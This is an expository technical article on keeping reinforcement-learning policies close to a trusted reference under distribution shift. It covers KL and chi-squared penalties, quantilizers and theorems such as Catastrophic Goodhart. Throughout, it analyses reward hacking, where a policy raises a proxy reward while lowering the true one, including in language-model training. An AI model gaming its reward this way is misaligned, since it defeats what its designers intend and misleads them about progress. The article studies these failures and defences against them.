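# Keeping a reinforcement-learning policy close to its training distribution in novel conditions

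## Why trained policies fail in unfamiliar conditions, and what staying close means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers use it to control robots, play games and shape the answers of chatbots. The resulting behaviour tends to be reliable in situations like those in training and much less reliable elsewhere, so many researchers try to keep such programs near behaviour, or near situations, that people already have reason to trust.

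The *state* of a robot delivering parcels in an office building is everything about the robot and its surroundings at a given moment that affects what happens next, such as its position, its speed and the people in the corridor. An *action* is a move such as driving forward, turning or stopping. The robot receives a *reward* after each action, a number that the designers chose, perhaps +1 for a delivered parcel and −1 for a collision. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. Training searches for a policy with a high expected sum of rewards, usually counting later rewards a little less.

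Now the company sends the robot outside, where it reaches a kerb. Training never included a kerb, so nothing in training determined what the network should output there. The network still outputs action probabilities, and they may look as definite as those it gives in a corridor. Researchers call such a state out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning rare or absent in the training data. Actions can also be OOD, as can state-action pairs. For example, the robot may have passed a certain door a thousand times but never reversed through it.

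### How a policy leaves familiar territory

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) splits one step of interaction into five parts, any of which can change while the others stay fixed: where an episode starts, how the true state turns into sensor readings, how the hardware turns the policy into actions, how the world responds to an action, and how rewards follow from results. For the delivery robot, these changes might be, in order, a start at a loading bay, low sun in the camera, a compressed network on a cheaper chip, wet leaves that lengthen the braking distance, and a new bonus for speed. The change may happen between training and use, or during use. Across published benchmarks and the paper's own small grid-world experiments, no learning method did best under every kind of change. A claim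 that a policy is "robust to distribution shift" therefore means little unless it specifies which part shifted.

Wibowo and colleagues use "distribution shift" only for changes in those five parts, excluding differences that arise only because learning altered the policy. Most writers use the term more loosely, for any difference between the situations met in training and those met in use. The looser sense is more useful for safety, because a robot that ends up in the road is a hazard whatever the cause.

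Current robot policies can fail much more often when conditions change. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested six publicly released policies, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands, on simulated manipulation tasks. All six succeeded between 96.5% and 98.1% of the time on the standard tasks. GR00T-N1.7 scored 97.9% on those tasks and 94.9% under altered lighting, but 64.4% when the camera moved and 38.4% when the change involved the robot itself. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), the benchmark that supplied the altered tasks, had found the same pattern in earlier policies. A new camera viewpoint or a new starting position of the robot reduced success the most, while changes of light and background had comparatively little effect.

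An unchanged average success rate can also hide changes in individual runs. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCasa-Shift*, paired each altered run of a simulated household task with an unaltered run from the same starting state and random seed. Turning an external camera by up to six degrees cut success by about 19 percentage points. Another camera setting left the success rate unchanged, although the two runs had different outcomes in 8 of 80 pairs. Policies of this type learn largely from demonstrations, so these results illustrate the general problem rather than one specific to reinforcement learning.

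A policy's own small errors can also lead it astray, even when the environment has not changed. Theorists have analyzed this most exactly for imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert's recorded demonstrations. The policy trains only on states that the expert visited. Suppose it errs with probability ε in each such state and, in the worst case, its first error makes that step and every later step of an H-step episode count as failures. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) calculates the expected number of failed steps. The probability that the first error comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, and an error then makes H − t + 1 steps fail. Multiplying these two quantities and summing over all t gives at most εH², capped at H. The square appears because a longer episode has both more chances to err and more steps left to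 fail after an error.

If a robot has a one-in-a-thousand chance of error at each step and never recovers, it loses an average of 4.9 steps on a 100-step route and 18.8 on a 200-step route, almost four times as many. If it recovered immediately from every error, it would lose an average of 0.1 steps on the shorter route and 0.2 on the longer one.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) derived the quadratic bound, and *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed the standard remedy, an algorithm called DAgger. DAgger runs the learner, has the expert label the states the learner reached with the correct actions, adds those labels to the dataset and trains again. If the policy then errs at rate ε on its own states, its extra cost over T steps is at most uTε, where u is the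 most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the task if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the bound grows linearly with T, but if the mistake can't be repaired, u grows with T and the bound is quadratic again. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that in the worst case no learner can avoid quadratic growth, even if it can query the expert during training. Their worst case is also a task in which a learner that gets lost cannot recover.

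Continuous actions, such as steering angles, can make the problem worse. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a smooth, deterministic policy that learns only from demonstrations can suffer errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that damps out disturbances by itself. Sufficiently varied demonstrations avoid this. Policies that use a richer kind of randomness or commit to several actions at a time can also help. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) gives the usual rationale for committing to several actions, which is that making fewer decisions per episode leaves fewer points for errors to compound. But if the system itself is unstable, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid exponential error growth.

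A reinforcement-learning policy is somewhat better protected against its own mistakes than a policy trained only by imitation, because it practises in the states those mistakes produce. This protection doesn't extend to states unlike those it practised in. For example, a robot that learned indoors to recover from brushing a wall will find that skill little help outdoors when one wheel is hanging in the gutter.

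The remaining option is to train the robot further outdoors, but every update changes the policy in old situations as well as new ones. This movement away from an earlier, trusted version is called policy drift. *RefineFly* (2026), a method for drones that follow spoken-style directions, rebalances the training scenes so that the drone learns more from its failures, but the paper warns that the new mix can itself cause drift and weaken the drone's existing navigation skills. Drift is more dangerous when the reward is faulty. Designers can only train on a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the outcome they want, and a policy can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward, which is called reward hacking. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from such training, describes a typical run in which reward rises steadily and training appears successful, while the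 policy moves further from the original and scores on held-out tests fall, usually between steps 100 and 300.

### Four things to stay close to

"Staying close" can refer to at least four things, so a designer needs to specify which one is meant. The designer can keep the new policy close to the *actions* of a reference policy (a trusted or earlier policy), so that in each state the robot reaches, it chooses roughly as the reference would. Or the designer can keep the robot close to the *states* that the reference visits, regardless of which actions it takes there. Someone who has logs but no trusted policy can keep the new policy close to the *recorded data*. Researchers usually do this in offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from a fixed dataset without new trials, and the person or program that produced the data is called the behaviour policy. Many training algorithms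 also limit how far each update moves the policy from its *previous version*, because that version generated the experience used for the update.

A policy can choose nearly the same actions as the reference policy and still reach very different states. Suppose the reference policy steers off the pavement with probability 0.001 at each step and the new policy with probability 0.01. They are hard to tell apart at any single step, since both stay on the pavement at least 99% of the time. Over a 200-step route, though, the reference leaves the pavement on 18% of trips and the new policy on 87%. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found a similar case in a simulator of diabetes patients. Their proxy reward put weight on the cost of insulin, and a policy that tended to give only slightly less insulin than the reference at each decision left patients' glucose levels far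 outside the healthy range.

Two policies can also choose different actions yet encounter mostly the same situations. For example, a robot that passes every bench on the left and one that passes every bench on the right take opposite actions at each bench but otherwise see the same streets.

Laidlaw and colleagues note that the distinction doesn't matter for a chatbot that gives one answer to one question, because the policy doesn't influence which question it gets and can only stay close in its answers. The distinction matters again when a model works through many steps and each step affects what it sees next. *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma* (2026) reports a loosely related problem in language-model training. The probabilities the model assigned to the *questions* kept drifting throughout training, despite a fixed limit on how far its responses could move. The training questions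 came from a fixed source, so the drift was in the model rather than its inputs, but it shows that limiting one distribution can leave another free to change.

Staying close to recorded data also differs from staying close to a reference policy. A dataset is finite and may mix several drivers, some of them bad, so a policy that stays close to it can repeat their mistakes. It also has no examples from places where nobody drove. A reference policy is a network, so it outputs action probabilities everywhere, even at a kerb that wasn't in its training data. Those probabilities are only a guess there, and a penalty for departing from them keeps the robot close to that guess.

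The version from one update ago changes with every update, so a hundred small steps can carry the policy far from where it started, even if each step stays well within its limit. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), which covers training image generators, identifies this drift as a source of reward hacking and adds a penalty for distance from the fixed original model to stop it. Not all developers of language models think this fixed reference is worth keeping. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from a course on training these models, describes several recent recipes that drop it and guard only against drift from the version that generated the latest samples.

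### Measuring the distance

To compare the states that two policies visit, researchers use the *occupancy measure*: how often, in discounted terms, a policy visits each state, or each pair of state and action. For a pair (s, a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 it is

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(the policy is in s and takes a at step t), with t = 0, 1, 2, …

With γ = 0.9, the state-action pair at the first step gets weight 0.1, the next 0.09, the next 0.081, and so on. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to one, so the occupancy measure is a probability distribution. A policy's average discounted reward is then the expected reward of a pair drawn from that distribution. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same average discounted reward under any reward function, which is why the measure matters so much for safety.

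The most common measure of difference between two distributions p and q is the Kullback–Leibler or *KL divergence*,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) · ln[p(a)/q(a)].

The KL divergence KL(p‖q) is the expected value, under p, of the log-ratio of the two probabilities, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when p and q are the same and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric. If p is the new policy and q is the reference, KL(p‖q) is called *reverse* KL and KL(q‖p) is called *forward* KL. Reverse KL becomes large when the new policy does things that the reference hardly ever does, and forward KL becomes large when the new policy stops doing things that the reference does. Suppose the reference takes three actions with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the new policy always takes the most common one. The reverse KL is ln(1/0.90), only about 0.105 nats, but the forward KL is infinite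 because the new policy gives zero probability to two actions that the reference sometimes takes.

Training penalties nearly always use the reverse KL divergence because it needs only samples from the policy being trained. *ARMOR* (2026) points out a drawback of this choice, which is that a policy can collapse onto a few shortcuts with little penalty, provided the reference policy had some probability of taking them.

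In the pavement example, the reverse KL between the two robots is only about 0.014 nats per step, but it adds up to about 1.2 nats over the steps each trip spends on the pavement. A limit on the total would therefore rule out a change that a limit on the per-step average would allow.

*Chi-squared divergence* is harsher on large ratios:

χ²(p‖q) = Σ p(a) · [p(a)/q(a) − 1].

KL divergence uses the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability, while chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself. An action that becomes a thousand times more likely than before contributes about 7 per unit of probability to the KL and 999 to the chi-squared. Either divergence can compare action probabilities in one state or occupancy measures.

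### Expected reward minus a penalty

The usual way to hold a policy to a reference is to subtract a KL penalty from the reward. In one state, with reference probabilities q(a) and rewards r(a), training looks for the p that maximises

Σ p(a) r(a) − β · KL(p‖q).

The number β is the price of distance, in units of reward per nat. The best p has a simple formula, and the derivation is short. Write out the KL and take −β outside; the two sums merge into

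−β · Σ p(a) · ln[ p(a) / (q(a) · exp(r(a)/β)) ].

This looks like a KL divergence from p to the terms q(a) · exp(r(a)/β), except that those terms need not add up to one. Let Z be their sum, and let t(a) = q(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z. The objective becomes

β · ln Z − β · KL(p‖t).

The term β · ln Z does not depend on p, and the KL divergence is at its minimum of zero when p equals t. So the best policy is t, which is the reference probability times exp(reward/β), normalised. Lambert calls it the reward-tilted reference.

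In language-model training, an action can be a whole response, and the formula applies as it stands. In a task with many steps, the same form holds in each state, but a long-run value that includes later rewards and penalties replaces the immediate reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as an update of beliefs, with the reference as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. They also explain that without a penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on whatever has the highest reward, even where variety was worth keeping.

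At a kerb, the robot can wait, cross at the signal, or cut through the traffic. The reward program counts time saved but not danger, so it wrongly gives cutting through a reward of 5.

| Action | Reference probability | Reward | Best policy at β = 5 | Best policy at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.90 | 0 | 0.868 | 0.342 |
| Cross at the signal | 0.09 | 1 | 0.106 | 0.093 |
| Cut through traffic | 0.01 | 5 (mistaken) | 0.026 | 0.565 |

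At β = 5, the formula multiplies the reference probabilities by 1, 1.22 and 2.72, which gives 0.900, 0.110 and 0.027. Dividing these by their sum, 1.037, gives the column in the table. The probability of cutting through rises from 1% to about 2.6%, and the policy's KL divergence from the reference is about 0.011 nats. At β = 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 148, the probability of cutting through is about 56%, and the KL divergence is about 1.95 nats. Lowering β from 5 to 1 therefore increases the KL divergence less than two hundredfold, but it increases the chi-squared divergence about a thousandfold, from 0.03 to 31. The good action, crossing at the signal, is slightly less likely under the weaker penalty because the mistaken reward shifts probability towards cutting through.

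Suppose that cutting through is really worth −5. The reference policy then earns a true average of 0.04, while the robot earns −2.73 at β = 1 and about −0.03 at β = 5. The loss is far smaller at β = 5, but both results are worse than leaving the policy alone. The proxy reward improved in both cases.

The same formula shows that a moving reference lets the policy drift further than a fixed one. If we train to the optimum at β = 5, make the result the new reference, and repeat, each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/5). After five rounds the total factor is exp(r), which gives the policy in the β = 1 column, with a 56% chance of driving into traffic. *What Broke & Why* advises that if the reference is meant to keep a policy close to the original model, updating it weakens that constraint, and a stronger penalty or an earlier stop is the better fix.

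### What these methods take for granted

Any argument from closeness to safety rests on four assumptions.

1. The reference is safe. A policy that cuts through traffic 1% of the time looks cautious in a table. A robot that stands at a kerb a hundred times a day would do it about once a day.

2. The reference is still safe in the new conditions. Its record comes from the corridors, and the penalty applies with the same force on the street.

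3. The distance measures what matters. KL divergence depends on probabilities and takes no account of damage, so a shift towards a fatal action can cost no more than an equal shift towards a harmless one. The distance may also concern actions when the danger lies in states, or the last update when the danger lies in the sum of all of them.

4. Safe behaviour lies nearby. Outdoors the right move may be one that the reference almost never made, such as reversing away from a cyclist. If the reference gives that move a probability of one in a million, then by the formula it needs a reward advantage of about 14β to draw level with the robot's habitual action. If the reference gives it a probability of zero, no reward is large enough.

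## Proofs that staying close limits harm

Theorists have proved three kinds of guarantee about keeping a new policy close to a reference policy. One limits the damage from a single training update. Another limits how likely the new policy can make an outcome that the reference policy rarely produces. The most recent limits the loss of true reward when the proxy reward is flawed. All three compare the two policies in the same environment and assume that the reference policy is safe there.

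### One update at a time

The *advantage* of an action in a given state is the extra long-run reward from taking that action once and then following the old policy as usual. A greedy update improves a policy by switching, in every state, to the action with the highest advantage. If the advantages are exact, this never makes the policy worse. In practice a neural network estimates them, and *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) points out that estimation errors often lead the greedy update to choose the wrong actions. A bad estimate can also send the robot into states where the estimates are even worse.

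Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a cautious version called conservative policy iteration. At each step the new policy follows the greedy policy with a small probability α and the old policy otherwise. They proved that the resulting change in average discounted reward satisfies

gain ≥ α/(1 − γ) · [Ā − 2αγM / (1 − γ(1 − α))].

Here Ā is the greedy policy's average advantage over the states that the old policy visits, and M is the largest size of that advantage in any one state. The proof starts from the fact that the new policy's gain over the old one equals the discounted sum of old-policy advantages that the new policy collects in the states it visits. Those states may differ from the ones where Ā was averaged. But with probability (1 − α)ᵗ the mixture has made only old-policy choices before step t, and then it is where the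 old policy would have been. It can be somewhere worse only in the remaining cases. For small α, the resulting loss is proportional to α², while the benefit of the greedy choices is proportional to α, so the new policy improves on the old one if Ā is positive and α is small enough.

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9, Ā = 0.1 and M = 1, the bound for switching fully to the greedy policy is −17, which is useless because the average reward cannot fall by more than 1. Mixing 0.25% of the greedy policy into the current one guarantees a gain of at least 0.00125.

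That gain is measured from starting states that the designer picks for training, and Kakade and Langford say that reward from the real starting states need not improve at every update. Their limit on how far the final policy falls short of the best one also depends on how often the best policy visits a state, divided by how often the trained policy visits it in training. If the best policy has to cross a kerb and training never included one, this ratio is infinite and the limit guarantees nothing.

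Few people train mixtures of policies. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the result to any pair of old and new policies:

true reward ≥ estimated reward − C · (largest KL divergence in any state), with C = 4γM/(1 − γ)².

The estimate scores the new policy as if it still visited the old policy's states, and M is now the largest absolute advantage of any single action. One of the two proofs runs the policies side by side with shared random numbers. *Total variation* is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into another. If the policies differ by at most α in total variation in each state, they can be made to choose the same action with probability at least 1 − α at each step, and they stay in the same state until they first choose different actions.

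The constant C is large for long tasks. At γ = 0.99, it is 39,600 times M. An update that moves a fraction α of the probability in each state has an apparent gain of at most 2αM/(1 − γ), and the total-variation form of the bound subtracts 4γα²M/(1 − γ)² from that gain. The bound can therefore guarantee an improvement only if α is below (1 − γ)/(2γ), which is about 0.5% at γ = 0.99.

Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical penalty would make the steps very small. Their practical algorithm, TRPO, instead sets a looser limit on the KL divergence, averaged over visited states. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) adds that a single penalty weight rarely suits different problems, or even different stages of one problem. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) showed that the averaged limit still bounds the worst-case loss,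 but this bound grows with the square root of the limit. For a limit of 0.01 nats and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 1,400 times the largest average advantage in any state. With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 100 in total, so the bound rules out no possible loss unless that advantage is below about 0.07.

In experiments, TRPO usually improves at each update, far more reliably than the worst case would suggest. PPO, the simpler method that largely replaced it, discourages large changes in action probabilities by clipping the ratio of new to old probabilities in the training objective. According to *Mirror Learning* (2022), PPO fails to constrain the size of updates, measured by either KL divergence or probability ratios, but still stabilises training on a wide range of tasks. The theorem inspired these algorithms but doesn't explain why they work. The theorem remains the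 usual starting point for language-model training. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) builds on it, and *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) again replaces the worst case over prompts with an average over a batch.

Because the reference policy changes with each update, these bounds do not limit how far the policy moves in total. Suppose the robot's steering angle follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and each update may change the policy by a KL divergence of up to 0.01 nats, which lets the mean shift by up to 0.14 degrees. A hundred such shifts in the same direction add up to 14 degrees. Because KL divergence grows with the square of the shift, the final policy is then 100 nats from the original, rather than the 1 nat obtained by adding up the updates.

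Conservative policy iteration can also end far from the policy it started with. Kakade and Langford's algorithm stops after at most 72R²/e² updates, where R is the largest reward and e is the error allowed in finding a greedy policy. With R = 1, e = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 7,200 updates, and each replaces at least 0.083% of the policy. After 7,200 updates, the original policy's share of the mixture is 0.25% or less.

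The theorem guarantees only that the reward used in training rises at every update. If that reward is a proxy, a designer would see the same steady rise during reward hacking.

### Capping how likely a bad outcome becomes

A fixed reference policy allows a different kind of guarantee. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the *quantilizer*, which ranks the reference policy's actions by proxy reward, keeps the top-ranked actions that make up a fraction q of the reference's probability, and samples from them. The main result in MIRI's *New paper* (2015) is that a quantilizer sampling from the top 10% has at most 10 times the reference's expected cost, and one sampling from the top 1% has at most 100 times.

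The proof is that discarding the rest and rescaling multiplies the probability of each remaining action by at most 1/q. The expected value of any measure of harm that is never negative therefore also grows by a factor of at most 1/q, and the designer doesn't need to know what the harm is.

In the kerb example, the two actions with the highest proxy rewards are cutting through traffic and crossing at the signal, which the reference chooses 1% and 9% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore cuts through 10% of the time and crosses at the signal 90% of the time. Its average true reward is 0.4, compared with 0.04 for the reference and −2.73 for the KL-penalised policy at β = 1. The quantilizer does better than the KL-penalised policy even though its KL divergence from the reference is higher, at 2.30 nats against 1.95. This is because it makes no action more than 10 times as likely,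 whereas the KL-penalised policy makes cutting through 56 times as likely. The result depends heavily on q, since a quantilizer with q = 0.01 always cuts through.

*when to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains why Taylor's rule takes this form. If a designer caps the ratio of each outcome's new probability to its old one, quantilizing earns the most proxy reward the cap allows. Taking the best of N samples from the reference also keeps this ratio at or below N.

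The quantilizer's guarantee requires that costs are never negative. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits the true reward into the proxy and a hidden remainder. If the remainder is never above c and averages at least −k under the reference, the quantilizer's true reward is at least its proxy reward minus (k + (1 − q)c)/q. Without the ceiling c, the reference could do great hidden harm and great hidden good that cancel on average, and the quantilizer might select only the harmful actions. Carey proved that only exact imitation of the reference has any guarantee in that case.

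Carey also tried the method on three simulated tasks with flawed proxies, using human demonstrations as the reference. Ordinary reinforcement learning gamed the proxy in all three. Quantilizers avoided the most severe gaming, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in a hopping task, and only at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those, a pinball game, was the only task that met the theorem's conditions. A network trained on a limited set of demonstrations only approximates a quantilizer, and the theorem doesn't cover the approximation error.

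The guarantee weakens quickly when a policy quantilizes separately at every step. Each step can multiply the probability of a sequence of actions by up to 1/q, so over T steps that probability can grow by a factor of up to (1/q)ᵀ. Suppose an accident requires ten particular choices in a row, each with probability 0.1 under the reference policy. The reference policy causes the accident once in ten billion attempts, but a quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes it every time if the proxy ranks each of those choices first. To limit the overall factor to 10 over a 200-step route, the robot could discard only the worst 1.1% of its options at each step.

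Quantilizing raises the risk of an accident less when the accident needs only one rare action. In the earlier pavement example, the reference policy has an 18% chance of leaving the pavement over 200 steps, and quantilizing at q = 0.9 raises this to at most 20%, although the general cap on the increase is a factor of over a billion.

One remedy is to choose a whole policy once and stick to it. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses an agent that picks at random among policies with high observed reward, favouring those that collect it across many states. If n states supply the high reward and the observed reward is false in k of them, the agent's long-run true reward is at least δ(1 − k/n), where δ is the observed reward it aims for. With δ = 0.8 and 5 false states out of 100, that is 0.76. However, the agent may spend much of its time travelling between high-reward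 states, which lowers the δ it can reach. A designer could also cap the ratio of the new policy's occupancy measure to the reference's. Expected discounted cost then rises by at most a factor equal to the cap, however long the task.

A KL limit gives a much weaker cap on rare events. Suppose an event has probability ε under the reference and x under the new policy. Lumping all outcomes into "event" and "no event" cannot increase the KL divergence, so a limit of K nats requires

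x · ln(x/ε) + (1 − x) · ln((1 − x)/(1 − ε)) ≤ K.

For ε = one in a million and K = 1 nat, the largest x that satisfies this is about 9.5%. A policy can reach it by multiplying the probability of every outcome in the event by about 95,000 and scaling down the rest. The KL divergence stays small because it depends on the logarithm of that factor, 11.5, weighted by the event's new probability of 9.5%. Lowering K to 0.1 nats still allows an x of 1.2%. With K = 1, making the event a thousand times rarer under the reference lowers the largest x only to 5.9%.

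By comparison, a chi-squared limit of 1 caps the probability of the same one-in-a-million event at about 0.1%, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 caps it at one in 100,000. A policy approaches these caps only if the proxy rewards the event. KL limits give the least protection when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few rare outcomes have enormous false rewards.

### When the proxy usually agrees with the true reward

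The caps above hold for any proxy, even a random one. Designers usually choose a proxy because it matches what they want in ordinary behaviour, and Laidlaw and colleagues base a theorem on this. They call a proxy *r-correlated* if it has a correlation of r > 0 with the true reward over state-action pairs drawn from the reference policy's occupancy measure. The two rewards can still differ greatly on pairs that the reference policy never visits. They define reward hacking as what happens when a policy trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

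Let σ and σ̃ be the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the reference, and let χ² be the chi-squared divergence of the new occupancy measure from the reference's. Then

(true gain)/σ ≥ (1/r) · [ (proxy gain)/σ̃ − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ].

Both gains are changes in average discounted reward relative to the reference. The proof rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference, then subtracts r times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder is the proxy's error, which has mean 0 and variance 1 − r² under the reference. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, when the distribution changes, the average of any quantity changes by at most its standard deviation under the original distribution times the square root of the chi-squared divergence (χ²). The error therefore contributes at most √((1 − r²) · χ²) to the proxy gain, and the rest of the proxy gain is r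 times the true gain.

This bound suggests training on the proxy reward minus λ√χ², with λ = σ̃√(1 − r²). A perfect proxy (r = 1) needs no penalty, while λ is 0.44σ̃ at r = 0.9 and 0.87σ̃ at r = 0.5. The bound is zero for the reference policy, so it is at least zero for a policy that maximises it, and that policy cannot earn less true reward than the reference.

The kerb shows how much depends on r. With the reference probabilities used so far, the correlation between the proxy (0, 1 and 5) and the true reward (0, 1 and −5) is −0.50, because the 1% of cases where the robot cuts through traffic outweigh all the agreement elsewhere. The theorem does not apply. If the reference cuts through once in a thousand times and crosses at the signal 9.9% of the time, the correlation is 0.56 and λ is 0.28. Now compare two new policies:

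| Change from the reference | Proxy gain | Penalty, λ√χ² | Net score | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross at the signal 49.9% of the time, wait less | 0.40 | 0.37 | +0.03 | +0.40 |
| Cut through traffic 10% of the time, wait less | 0.50 | 0.87 | −0.38 | −0.50 |

The dangerous policy scores higher than the good one on the proxy, but the penalty reverses that order. The theorem guarantees only that the good policy's true gain is at least 0.05, an eighth of its actual gain.

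To set λ, a designer has to know r, which requires true rewards for a sample of the reference policy's behaviour. A sample of a few hundred kerbs might easily contain no case of cutting through traffic. The estimated correlation would then be perfect, and the recommended penalty would be zero.

The theorem also requires that the new policy visit only state-action pairs that the reference visits, so it gives no guarantee for a manoeuvre that the reference lacks. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that the guaranteed gain, in units of σ, is at most (1 − √(1 − r²))/r times √χ², or 0.27 times √χ² at r = 0.5. This limit shrinks as the proxy gets worse, despite the factor 1/r in the bound. Whether the method allows any improvement depends on the task. For every r between 0 and 1, they constructed one task in which some policy improves both rewards but the bound never rises above zero, and another in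 which maximising the bound gives the best possible policy.

### Why limits on actions alone are not enough

Most training penalties compare action probabilities, which are much easier to compute than occupancy measures. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that almost no penalty of this kind can support a similar guarantee. Their result covers every *f-divergence* (a family that includes KL and chi-squared) and any increasing rescaling of one. For each such penalty and each r, some task has a policy that improves the penalised proxy score but earns less true reward than the reference.

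The task has four states with rewards of +1 or −1. In two of them the proxy reward equals the true reward, and an agent that starts in either one stays there. In the third state the true reward is +1 and the proxy reward is −1, and in the fourth the true reward is −1 and the proxy reward is +1. The only relevant choice is whether to move from the third state to the fourth, and an agent that moves cannot return. The reference policy moves with probability 1 − γ at each step, and the new policy moves with probability 2(1 − γ).

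At γ = 0.99, the probability of moving rises only from 1% to 2%, but the agent has many chances to move and can't undo the move. With r = 0.5, the average true reward falls from 0 to −0.083 and the proxy rises by the same amount, while the discounted average KL divergence is only about 0.0003 nats. A KL penalty would need a weight above 250 to rule out this policy. At γ = 0.999 the weight would have to exceed 2,500, and it grows without limit as the horizon lengthens. An occupancy penalty measures the change directly, because the agent spends noticeably more time in the fourth state. The proof shows that a designer can't trust an action penalty without knowing how small changes in action affect which states the agent visits. It doesn't show that action penalties fail in every task.

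Single-turn chatbot training avoids this problem because the policy does not affect the question. The question's probability cancels in the ratio of two policies' occupancy measures, so any f-divergence between those measures equals the average divergence between the policies' answers. For KL divergence, Laidlaw and colleagues proved that the equality also holds when each token (a word or piece of a word) counts as a separate action. Their proof requires that only the policy's tokens change the text and that only one sequence of tokens leads to each state. A user's reply or a software tool's result breaks the first condition, so the exception does not cover models that work as agents.

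The theorem's guarantee does not apply to the usual KL penalty, even for a single answer, because a policy can have a small KL divergence from the reference but a huge chi-squared divergence. The policy that raises the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 9.5% has a KL divergence of one nat and a chi-squared divergence of about 9,000.

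## Proofs that a closeness penalty can fail

Theorists have proved that a KL penalty can fail in two ways. It can fail even with a perfectly safe reference policy if the proxy reward is occasionally wrong by an enormous amount. It can also fail when the reward is modest in size, if the reference policy is only a learned imitation of the people designers trust.

### Rare errors of enormous size

The proxy reward can be written as the true reward plus an error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a. Power laws, which describe wealth and many financial returns, are heavy-tailed. Bell curves and exponential distributions are *light-tailed*.

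Suppose the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy and has a finite average. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, for any target M and any KL limit ε above zero, some distribution of outcomes then has an average proxy reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference below ε.

The proof constructs a policy from the reference by choosing a high reward threshold t and raising the probability of exceeding it to c/t. It scales all probabilities above t up by one factor and all those below t down by another. Rewards above t average more than t, so this adds at least about c to the mean reward. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · ln(1/P), where P is the reference's probability of exceeding t. In a heavy tail, ln(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence falls to zero as t rises, while the increase in mean reward stays at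 least about c.

Take a reward that is never below 1 and exceeds t with probability 1/t². Its average is 2, and it exceeds one million once in a trillion tries. Now raise that chance to 1 in 100,000. Rewards above one million average two million, so the mean rises by about 20. The KL divergence is

10⁻⁵ · ln(10⁻⁵/10⁻¹²) + (1 − 10⁻⁵) · ln[(1 − 10⁻⁵)/(1 − 10⁻¹²)] ≈ 0.00015 nats.

Moving the threshold further out makes the same gain cheaper, or a much larger gain cheaper than the original one:

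| Threshold | Reference's chance of exceeding it | New chance | Rise in mean reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One million | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁵ | 20 | 0.00015 |
| One billion | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 20 | 0.0000002 |
| One billion | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁶ | 2,000 | 0.00003 |

The recipe gives a very different result for an exponential reward, which exceeds t with probability e^(−t). With c = 10 and a threshold of 1,000, it raises the mean reward by about 10, but the KL divergence is also about 10 nats, and a higher threshold doesn't reduce it.

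Mroueh (2024) shows in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that a policy's average reward can differ from the reference's by at most σ√(2 · KL) if the reward's tails under the reference are no heavier than those of a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the true reward meets this condition with σ = 1, the limit at 0.00015 nats is 0.017. A policy matching the first row of the table would therefore gain 20 in proxy reward while its average true reward stayed within 0.017 of the reference's.

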